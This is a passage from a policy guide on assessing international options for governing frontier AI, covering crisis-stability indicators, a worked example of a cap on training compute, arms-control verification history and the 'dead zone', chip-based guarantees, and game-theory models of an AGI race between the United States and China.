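| Behaviour in a crisis | Does the option raise or lower what a state gains by striking first? | Number of sites an attacker must disable; time to rebuild them | A strike would gain little | A few hits would settle the contest |
| | Does it create a date after which a state expects to be helpless? | Official forecasts; expiry dates in the agreement | No such date | A known date that is getting close |
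| | Can the two sides clear up an incident quickly? | Response times in drills on a shared channel | Hours | No channel, or no reply |
| Capacity to act and defend | Can the state still do what it needs AI for? | Performance of permitted systems on named government tasks | The tasks get done | The state gives them up or depends on a rival |
| | Can it absorb an AI-assisted attack and respond? | Time to repair software and restore services in exercises | Repairs outpace attacks | Attacks outpace repairs |
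| Nonproliferation | When do more actors gain a dangerous capability? | Date when a model that anyone can download first passes a test for it | Later than without the option | No later, or sooner |
| | Can someone steal or smuggle what the option holds back? | Independent break-in tests; chips found in the wrong hands | Rarely | Routinely |
| Risk control | Must a developer stop when tests reveal danger? | Runs and releases delayed or cancelled, and who ordered it | An outsider can order a stop and has done so | The developer decides alone |
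| | Do serious incidents fall relative to use? | Incident reports that the law requires, per unit of use | The rate falls while reporting stays complete | The rate rises, or nobody has to report |

The answer to the first question depends as much on officials' beliefs as on equipment. RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks. An option will not slow officials down if it changes the real balance but not their beliefs about it. Budgets are a better sign of those beliefs than speeches, because a government can praise restraint while ordering more chips.

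It also matters which race the evaluator means, because an option can slow one race without slowing the others. RAND (2026) divides national competition in AI into five related races, including those to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI across the economy.

The crisis questions need separate answers, because a model can produce conflict even when both sides would gain from peace. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's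 dilemma. This result depends on the model's assumptions and is not a prediction of what the two governments will do, but it is a reason not to assume that regular contact will calm a crisis.

Two points favour measuring capacity by testing permitted systems on tasks the government actually has, rather than by counting models or chips, which would be misleading. First, in the same RAND work on the five races, AI's value is the benefit that remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. Second, Mitre adds that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first.

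The wrong indicator can also make an option look better than it is. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) identified a persistent gap between the usual measures of AI progress and the capabilities that matter most for national security. For example, a rising score on a general exam is weak evidence that a model can help a nonexpert build a weapon.

Only the present rules have a track record, so much of the evidence will come from precedents, exercises, models and argument. An evaluator should label each answer with the kind of evidence that supports it, and write "unknown" where there is none.

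### Five choices to state before answering

Two careful people can answer the same questions differently because they start from different premises. Five premises affect the answers enough that the evaluator should write them down.

The baseline is what would happen without the option, which is rarely the same as today's situation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that international cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security around models preserve the American lead. An evaluator who expects these measures to work will see much less benefit in a treaty than one who expects rivals to steal the models.

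The next question is whose interests count. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Doing so would add to American capacity, but Beijing would see it quite differently, and a third country might worry about one more country having the technology. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists dominance by technologically advanced countries as a problem in AI governance, and points to the UN climate convention as a model of equal participation with duties that differ between countries. An agreement that suits the two leading countries may do little for others, so the evaluator should record effects on other countries separately rather than average them in.

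Each question also needs to state the period it covers. CNAS divides the emergence of AGI into four phases: both states are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Threats of sabotage might work in the first phase and fail in the third. CNAS warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs a way to live with AI in which people keep meaningful agency, and a security architecture stable enough to let them build that way of life. An option could provide stability during the transition but have no plan for what comes after.

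The assumed speed of progress can change the verdict by itself. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) says that nobody can know the exact path of AI, and recommends humility in comparing strategies. Six RAND exercises, reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), show how much the assumption matters. In each, a simulated National Security Advisor led a discussion of the same crisis, and participants recommended a course of action for the President. Intelligence reports said that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claimed to have reached it and asked for government support. Participants who believed that AGI gave a lasting advantage to the first state to reach it wanted an aggressive response, fast enough to bypass normal government procedure. Those most worried about safety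 were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants reached different views from the same scenario, though the exercises can't show who was right. An evaluator should therefore answer the questions for at least two speeds of progress and note which answers change.

Finally, the evaluator should assess an option's chance of adoption separately from its effects if adopted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, dismisses a voluntary moratorium as "more an aspiration than a viable plan". That may well be true, but it is a judgement about whether states would agree and comply, not about how safe they would be if they did. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposals for AI arms control tend to select limits that are both mutually desirable and technically feasible to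 verify. This is sensible for a negotiator who needs a result this year, but it removes options before anyone has examined their effects. The evaluator should also assess compliance separately from adoption, since states can sign an agreement and then break it.

### Two common faults

The easiest mistake is to count one effect twice. Mitre's account of wonder weapons already includes faster racing and new risks of proliferation, and both appear again under his other headings. Barnett and Scher list an arms race among the drawbacks of a national project and also rate the project's risk of war as high, though they describe racing as something that worsens the core risks, including war. This does no harm in their table because they don't add up the ratings, but anyone who did would penalise the project twice for the same race. A workable rule is to record an effect under the criterion where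 the damage occurs, and under another only if separate evidence shows a further effect.

The other fault is to compare an option at its best with its rivals at their worst. *Superintelligence Strategy* judges the weakest version of a moratorium, a voluntary one in which each power hopes the others will also stand down. Barnett and Scher do the opposite when they compare a halt that already works with a national project that may fail in seven ways. An evaluator can avoid this fault by describing each option twice, once as its supporters expect it to work and once as it would probably work with ordinary delay, cheating and error, and then comparing the options under the same assumptions.

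### A worked case: a cap on single training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree that from 2027 through 2030 no developer in either country may use more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a single training run. That is 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The agreement doesn't limit the number of runs, the stock of chips or the use of finished models. It resembles one part of the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which takes nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents.

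The baseline is current rules together with American export controls on chips. The interests considered are those of the two governments, with effects on others noted separately, and the period is the four years of the agreement. The rate of progress is based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of a threefold gain from better algorithms each year. The answers assume that both sides keep to the cap, except where the question is about cheating.

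How much the cap restrains progress depends on the baseline. If methods become three times as efficient each year, after four years a run at the cap would achieve what takes 81 times as much computing power with today's methods, so capability would keep rising from today's level. But the uncapped run that Belfield projected for 2030 would use 200 times as much computing power as the cap allows, which makes the cap a severe restraint compared with that future.

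On stability, the cap removes the incentive to train a larger model because the rival might. It leaves both sides free to buy chips for more runs, for military use and for serving customers, so budgets might not fall. The danger from cheating depends on how many chips a cheater can bring together. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a million chips would need about 290 days for a run ten times over the cap, and ten million would need about 29. Inspectors who came every three months would have three chances to notice the slower run and might miss the faster one. A limit on the size of clusters would help more than a lower cap. All this assumes that inspectors can recognise a forbidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technical means proposed for this, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proofs of what a developer trained, are not yet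 good enough for governance, so for now the cap does badly on the second stability question.

The cap would leave the data centres where they are, so it would do little to change what a surprise attack on them could achieve in a crisis. It could weaken the motive for preventive attack, because each side would have less reason to expect the other to pull decisively ahead. But the expiry date works against this, since both governments would know that the race could restart in January 2031 and could spend 2030 stockpiling chips for it. Automatic renewal, with a long notice period for leaving, would reduce the problem. The incident channel the governments agreed on in September would also have to handle accusations of cheating, and nobody yet knows how quickly it would work.

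Under the cap, both states would keep most of their capacity to act, because they could still train models far larger than GPT-4 and run them without limit. The cap would constrain the side with more chips more heavily, because that side could no longer use them to train larger models than its rival. With export controls in force, that side is probably the United States, so the US could see the cap as a concession while China sees it as a gain. Developers in other countries would not be bound and might eventually overtake both. Any benefit to defence would come from slower improvement in attackers' tools, since the cap does not fix any software.

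The effect on nonproliferation is mixed. If dangerous capabilities reach the leading laboratories later, they should also reach models that anyone can download later. However, laboratories that can't use more computing power will work harder on methods that need less, and those methods would also help people who own few chips. Existing models would be as easy to steal as before. Measuring the gap between leaders and followers could mislead, because followers would catch up with leaders held at the cap. The policy would then appear to have failed even if every dangerous capability arrived years later than it would have otherwise.

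The cap does worst on the first question about risk control. It stops a training run for being too large, even if tests show little danger, and it allows a dangerous model if the run was small enough. Narayanan and colleagues list the use of computing power as a proxy for risk among the assumptions that the California bill and the senators' framework share. Nobody yet knows whether the cap would make serious incidents rarer. A slower race would give researchers more time to make systems safe. But an evaluator who has already credited the cap with slowing the race should credit it again here only if there is evidence that laboratories would use the extra time for safety.

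The cap's chance of adoption is a separate matter, and at present it looks low. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observed that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from ambitious rules for fear of falling behind. RAND's model of the race suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence, a stricter measure than this cap, would serve a state's own interest. The answer depends most on how much harm the state expects from losing control of such a system. A moratorium also becomes more attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller and if states are less sure that superintelligence is possible. The paper concludes that competition still dominates but that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. An AI-enabled terrorist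 attack or a near miss could change governments' estimates quickly. That would make the cap easier to sign, but it would not extend the cap's expiry date or close its gap in risk control.

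## Check whether the limited activity can be seen and told apart

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no procedure for verifying that they comply. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret weapons programme for years. An analyst who rated the treaty on its text alone would have scored it highly on nonproliferation and risk control, even though outsiders could not reliably tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant.

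The same mistake is easy to make with frontier AI. A limit reassures a rival, or deters cheating, only if somebody can see the limited activity and tell it apart from what is still allowed. Options that fail this check would otherwise be rated too highly, often on several criteria at once, so the check has to come before the ratings. Verified limits most obviously depend on being able to see and distinguish the activity, but threatened sabotage depends on it just as much, and the owner of a targeted project will not help its rivals observe it. A national project and riding out rely less on a rival's promises, so poor observation weakens them less.

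### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, and every modern arms control agreement limits something that also has a civil use. Dual use alone can't explain why states have limited warships and missiles but not cyber weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) traces the difference to two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a merchant ship because it has heavy guns and armour and takes years to build. Biotechnology is at the other extreme, because some lethal agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. The harder the uses are to tell apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs.

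Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The cheaper a technology is and the more applications it has, the more integrated it becomes. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected state. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check a limit on armed drones may also learn how the country's other military drones work, how many it could build in a war, which buildings an enemy should bomb, and how the manufacturer makes its power systems.

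Vaynman and Volpe argue that an agreement survives only if each side can detect violations. If permitted and forbidden uses look alike, satellites and spies can't tell them apart, so inspectors have to examine the technology closely. If the technology is also widespread, close examination exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. When both problems are severe, any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals more than the inspected state will accept, a combination they call the dead zone.

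| Type of technology | Main obstacle | Episodes in the data | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart, few uses | Neither is severe | 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of checks |
| Hard to tell apart, few uses | Detecting violations | 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspections of a narrow field, or no agreement |
| Easy to tell apart, many uses | Disclosing secrets | 16, including warships and aircraft | Agreements checked by intelligence or restricted inspections |
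| Hard to tell apart, many uses (the dead zone) | Both | 5, including cyber weapons, and drones since 2006 | No agreement, or one without verification |

### What the historical cases show

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. By their coding, 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. This count probably overstates the support for the theory, because they coded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and they count motor vehicles as strong support even though their data include no attempt to negotiate a limit on them.

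Better evidence comes from rockets and satellites, which changed in opposite directions while the same two governments negotiated over both. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked to inspect both kinds of facility, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in underground silos at remote ranges, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads above ground, so American intelligence could easily tell them apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

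In the same decade, it became harder to tell harmless satellites from weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. When the two governments discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Inspections might have helped, but they would have disclosed information about satellites that by then supported conventional forces and many commercial services. A 1984 Reagan administration report concluded that the information disclosed could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed to produce a ban. Poor relations alone can't explain why, because the two governments signed the second SALT treaty in June 1979, while the anti-satellite talks were already stalling.

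The same nuclear plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and much of the work towards a weapon looks peaceful until a late stage. Intrusive inspections can still succeed because nuclear plants are isolated from most other military and economic activity, which makes states willing to let inspectors in. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they raised no concern about the rest of the country's defences. One benefit they saw was that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

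Technology is not decisive by itself. Vaynman and Volpe hold other causes constant in their theory, but they say that politics also matters. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible.

### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

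The idea of the dead zone is based on an earlier theory. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep paying for arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. But inspecting may give the other side a military advantage.

Their model gives a minimum level of monitoring. Let q be the chance that a cheat succeeds in arming within a given period, and d the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. R is the value of the agreement to the cheat, G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, a state will comply when

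[q + (1 − q)d]R ≥ qG − c

The left side is what the cheat expects to lose, since the agreement ends if the arming succeeds or if monitoring detects it. The right side is the temptation to cheat. In a made-up example, R is 10, G is 60 and c is 1. If q is 10%, monitoring must detect at least 44% of attempts. If faster conversion raises q to 15%, it must detect about 76%.

There is also a maximum level of access, beyond which the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather attack or build more arms than keep the agreement. If the maximum in this example is the access needed to catch 60% of attempts, an agreement is possible at the slower speed of conversion but not at the faster one, even though neither state has become more hostile. Coe and Vaynman show that without this maximum, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat.

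Iraq before the 2003 war is their starkest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The Special Security Office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the presidential palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Full inspection would have exposed his personal security to the United States, which was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed people in inspection teams. Many American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt. An analyst should be slow to infer guilt when a country keeps foreign inspectors out of its data centres.

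The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better design can make inspection less intrusive. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The eventual solution included a sensor at one production plant that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

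The two articles disagree about why the missile talks of the 1970s succeeded where the freeze had failed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, while Vaynman and Volpe say that the change in the rockets and their launch sites mattered more. Proposals to verify AI agreements divide in the same way, since some would build better instruments and others would make the forbidden activity look different from what is allowed.

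### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations, under which an international authority would control the raw materials for nuclear energy and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. This would have made violations easier to recognise. If no country may run its own enrichment plant, inspectors who find one do not have to work out what it is for.

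The plan failed anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* collects other scholars' explanations, including growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One study concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. Being able to tell uses apart is therefore not enough to make an agreement succeed if it seems to lock in one side's lead.

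The trade-off between transparency and security probably made matters worse. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections do more harm to a state that controls its press and keeps its economy and armed forces secret, because inspectors would learn more that is new. Stalin's Soviet Union was such a state. By the same reasoning, identical inspection rules for American and Chinese data centres would probably not harm the two governments equally.

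### Where frontier AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone. The signs of a system's purpose may lie deep in its code, and states will refuse to show code that could reveal other weapons or products. In a 2025 chapter for Perry World House, they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for this reason. Inspectors would probably need the algorithms, training data and plans for using the model.

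However, their 24 cases do not include AI. They left out technologies that only enable other weapons, partly because states have had little reason to limit such technologies, so their view of AI is a prediction from the theory. The prediction is strongest for a ban on military AI, which requires inspectors to establish a system's purpose, whereas a cap on training requires them to establish how much computation was used. Frontier AI is easier to classify if each activity has its own entry.

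| Activity | What an outsider can see | How alike permitted and forbidden cases are | What close inspection exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Big data centres, chip deliveries, power supply | They differ in size if the rule limits size; they look the same if it limits purpose | Training methods, data, other work at the site |
| Running models at scale | The data centres, but not the tasks | Nearly identical | Users' requests, including those of governments |
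| Fine-tuning | Very little | Nearly identical | The new training data and the model's purpose |
| Military integration | The weapon, if it differs from civil equipment | Depends on the weapon | Its performance and weaknesses |

A rule on the size of training runs is the most promising of these. It somewhat resembles the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which capped the tonnage of large warships and relied on ordinary intelligence to detect breaches. Spies could see a battleship under construction, so a large breach would show up long before the ship was finished. The comparison is imperfect because, although a data centre is as hard to hide as a shipyard, the same chips can train a new model one week and serve customers the next. Outsiders can see how much training a site could do, but they need records from inside to learn how much it has done.

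Running models at scale fits the dead zone closely. A company may serve a hospital and a defence ministry from the same building, and the clearest evidence of a forbidden use would be the users' requests, which few governments would let a rival read.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, usually for a particular task. It can turn a general model into a specialised one with few chips and little time. In the inequality, q is high, so monitoring would have to be close to perfect, but there is hardly anything to monitor from outside.

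Military integration varies most in how easily it can be seen and told apart from civilian activity. A cruise missile still looks like a weapon whatever software guides it, and inspectors can count missiles without reading their code. Small military drones are already hard to tell from civilian ones, and in Vaynman and Volpe's data they enter the dead zone in 2006. Vaynman and Volpe warn in their 2025 chapter that AI could push more weapons the same way. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so a cargo ship with automatic navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant vessel.

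As with nuclear technology, civil and military work on AI overlap for most of the way, and a country with a large civil programme can turn to weapons quickly. AI chips also resemble fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, because they are a physical input that governments can try to count and control. But AI is more closely integrated with the rest of a country's military and economy. Nuclear inspections were tolerable because a visitor to a power reactor learns little about a country's armed forces or banks, whereas a visitor to a large data centre might learn about both. Inspectors can also test uranium to find its level of enrichment, while a chip may keep no trace of what it computed.

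*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and finds the comparison useful even where it fails, because knowing why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also instructive. The lesson from inspections is to look for methods that confirm one fact about a data centre while revealing as little else as possible.

### Compute as a visible stand-in

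The simplest way to deal with the dead zone is to monitor computing power instead of models. Governments would register chip factories, advanced chips and large data centres, then compare the totals with what each developer declares. The method suits large training runs, which need many chips for a long time, and doesn't require reading a model's code.

Parts of it already exist, because companies have to estimate their training compute to know whether the EU and Californian laws apply to them. But domestic reporting falls far short of a count that a rival government can confirm.

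The method's main weakness is that computing power becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as algorithms improve. It may also miss chips shipped before registration began, and it reveals little about fine-tuning or how people use finished models.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let inspectors check how a data centre's chips are used without seeing its secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small processor attached to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm what the chip has done, such as whether it took part in a run above a limit, and could also block forbidden operations. Like the sensor in the missile treaty, it would in principle confirm compliance and keep other information private.

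Rivals would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie consider adapting existing security chips, designing new ones jointly, or fitting two processors, one from each bloc, that must give matching outputs before the chip continues. If either side used a hidden weakness in its own processor, the other processor would expose it. In their example, the second processor raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. They also want an international body to watch the factories, keep a register of chips and examine a random sample of finished devices.

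The arithmetic of sampling shows what such a system can protect. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000 and always recognise a compromised one, the chance of catching at least one of n compromised devices is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is only 1% for 10 compromised devices, about 63% for 1,000, and above 99% for 5,000. A secret training run would need many compromised chips, so sampling is a real obstacle to it. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a few compromised chips would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning or use, and that one might be enough to extract a powerful model from the system.

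The flexHEG's proponents believe a basic version could be developed fairly quickly, but expect the first versions to be improvised and perhaps not trustworthy between rivals. A flexHEG is also more ambitious than the meters and proofs that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found unready, so an analyst should treat it as a research proposal. Even with a perfect device, existing ordinary chips would have to be tracked some other way.

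### Several layers of checks

Layered verification combines chip registers, customs records, inspections, staff interviews, whistleblower protection and spying, so no single method has to catch every violation. If three checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and fail independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%.

It is hard to justify assuming that different checks fail independently. A register, a customs check and a hardware guarantee may all miss the same secret factory, because all three begin with chips that someone has declared. If so, the second and third checks add very little. Spies and whistleblowers can find a project that never entered the official records, which makes them more valuable than you would expect from their individual success rates. Aarne and Petrie similarly pair supervision of chip production with an active search for people trying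 to evade it.

The layers are at different stages of development. Intelligence agencies and customs services already work on related problems, but international inspection of data centres still needs an agreement that defines the inspectors' powers. Extra layers also create security risks, because an interview or a site visit can reveal secrets that a chip count would not. A package of checks can therefore meet the detection requirement but be more intrusive than the inspected state will accept.

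### A cartel that marks military systems

Vaynman and Volpe's answer, in the Perry World House chapter, is to change what military AI looks like. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on distinct hardware, or record their reasoning in a form people can audit. Members would sell advanced military AI only to countries that had adopted the standards.

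The history of rockets offers some evidence that policy can make a technology more distinguishable. Generals wanted missiles in silos so that they would survive an attack, and the silos also made them easy to identify. Leading states might want their weapons to be distinguishable because visible weapons deter others better, and because being able to tell weapons apart leaves room for later agreements. Companies might support such a policy to keep their markets. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when it faced losses of up to $600 million a year from exclusion.

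Even so, the scheme is less developed than flexHEGs. Vaynman and Volpe offer only preliminary examples of the rules and leave the details to a later study. The most serious objection is that a mark identifies only the systems whose owners chose to apply it. An unmarked system may be civilian, or it may belong to a state that is cheating, and auditors who try to find out will be hindered by the secrecy that the mark was supposed to protect.

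Vaynman and Volpe also say that members would comply only if a secret lead would be short and bring a limited advantage, the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals, and the rules did not reveal sensitive corporate information. These conditions exclude the most feared scenario in an AGI race, in which a brief lead becomes permanent dominance. The cartel could make ordinary military competition easier to follow but would do little about a dangerous civilian model.

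Where no method works, their 2023 article suggests limiting behaviour instead of capability. States could forbid attacks on hospitals or nuclear command systems, for example, and judge compliance by whether such attacks occur. This avoids most inspections, but other states can respond only after the damage is done. The approach may be acceptable for a minor cyberattack but is a poor safeguard against an irreversible accident.

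### Lower the confidence, then test the score

When an analyst rates an option, poor observation is a reason to doubt only those effects that depend on somebody else's compliance. Spare power supplies, for example, help a country whether or not its rival keeps a promise.

For every other effect, the analyst answers three questions using methods that exist today:

- Can the party doing the checking see the activity?
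- Can it tell a violation from permitted work before the violator gains an important advantage?
- Will the inspected party accept the access this requires?

Confidence starts at high, medium or low, depending on the rest of the evidence, and drops one level for each answer of "no" or "unknown". A "no" to the second question makes it low regardless of the starting level. A method still in development can support a separate, conditional rating, such as "medium if hardware guarantees work and both sides trust them".

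The analyst should leave the score unchanged at this stage, because poor observation doesn't prove cheating, and record a second score for the case in which one side cheats undetected. A wide gap between the two scores shows that the option depends heavily on trust. Keeping confidence separate from the score also avoids counting poor detection twice, since one of the stability tests already covers it.

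Under this rule, a cap on the total computation in a training run gets low confidence for now, because inspectors cannot reliably confirm what a rival's chips have done. A limit on the number of chips at one site can keep medium confidence if the parties agree to have the chips counted, although a developer might still link several sites. A ban on fine-tuning models for military use gets low confidence however carefully it defines the term. The draft halt needs more than one rating, because a very large data centre is far easier to find than a room with slightly more than 16 advanced chips.

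## Judge the effect on stability between major powers

An option slows an arms race only if it changes what a government expects to gain or lose by building faster, regardless of the option's stated aims. The analyst therefore lists those incentives and identifies which ones the option changes, in which direction, and for which country. Building a game-theory model helps because the analyst has to write the incentives down, but the model's assumptions determine much of the result.

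### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the contest as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls below one half, to x. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

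| A country's expected payoff | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| It accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x. That improvement, which we can call the prize for speed, is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). Racing pays whatever the rival does when

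(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Both countries then accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if neither had, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the prize for speed is smaller than c, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Neither country gains by abandoning restraint alone, but a country whose rival is already racing suffers c anyway, so joining in can only improve its position.

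Abraham and colleagues give no numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. Let A be 100, B 40, x 20% and c 10. The prize for speed is 0.3 × 60 = 18, well above c. Each country gets 70 if both show restraint and 60 if both race. If only one races, it gets 78 and the other gets 42.

Under these payoffs, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than the prize for speed divided by c. In the starting case that ratio is 180%, so a country should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

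| Change to the starting case | Prize for speed | c | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | No level is enough |
| The second mover gets 70 instead of 40 | 9 | 10 | Above 90% |
| Both governments learn that c is 20 | 18 | 20 | Above 90% |
| The slower country notices early and reacts, so x is 40% | 6 | 10 | Above 60% |
| The second mover gets 70 and c is 20 | 9 | 20 | Above 45% |

Sharing benefits works by making second place less bad. The winner would not have to give up much, since a transfer of 14 from the first mover to the second would bring the prize for speed below 10. But the winner has to keep its promise to share after it has won, when the loser is least able to enforce it.

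Penalties work differently. A country gains 8 by racing while the other holds back, so an expected penalty above 8 makes restraint stable. If monitoring catches only half of all breaches, the penalty itself must exceed 16. Once both are racing, a country that stopped alone would lose 18, so the expected penalty for continuing would have to exceed 18. Under these assumptions, ending a race takes more than twice the expected penalty needed to prevent one.

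### What the assumptions decide

Mutual racing is always stable in this model because of the strong assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If the second racer added more than 18 to the shared loss, a country would do better to stay out and let its rival race alone.

The model also assumes that B is positive, so the loser always gets something. Many people who want to race fear subjugation, which would make B negative. With B at −50, the prize for speed rises to 45, and only a very large shared danger could outweigh it. Two people who disagree only about B can therefore reach opposite conclusions about racing.

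Finally, both countries are assumed to have the same payoffs and beliefs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and cite evidence that the United States concentrates on developing frontier models while China may put more weight on adopting them widely. Suppose second place is therefore worth 70 to China but only 40 to the United States. China would hold back if the United States did, but the United States races whatever China does, so China races too because that still improves its odds. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take a similar view of the real situation, arguing that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

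### Repeated choices

Governments can change course as they learn about each other, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to race permanently if the other races. This simplified version assumes that both countries earn the same before AGI arrives, whatever pace they choose. Restraint is stable if c is greater than the prize for speed multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With the starting numbers, that chance must be below about 56%.

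A round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Slow detection makes each round longer, which raises the chance that the race ends before anyone can retaliate. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is also harder to sustain when the players know which round is last. Nobody holds back in the last round because nobody can retaliate afterwards, and players who expect this have no reason to hold back in the round before either. This counts against agreements with a fixed expiry date.

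Repetition has the opposite effect in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies* model, by Philip Root, which also allows for decisive weapons and pre-emptive strikes. This is probably because repetition helps only if both sides expect to be around to benefit from restraint, and a decisive weapon or a first strike could remove that expectation. But Root also finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both RAND models, then, the main hope for cooperation is that both governments come to fear the same disaster.

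### When a moratorium serves self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lets the countries start from unequal positions. Each either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which removes the risk but slows it down. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. C is the harm from losing control, measured against the value of a safe win, and σ is the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. For two equal countries, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds:

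| Case | A mutual pause can hold if C exceeds | Each country pauses even if its rival races if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
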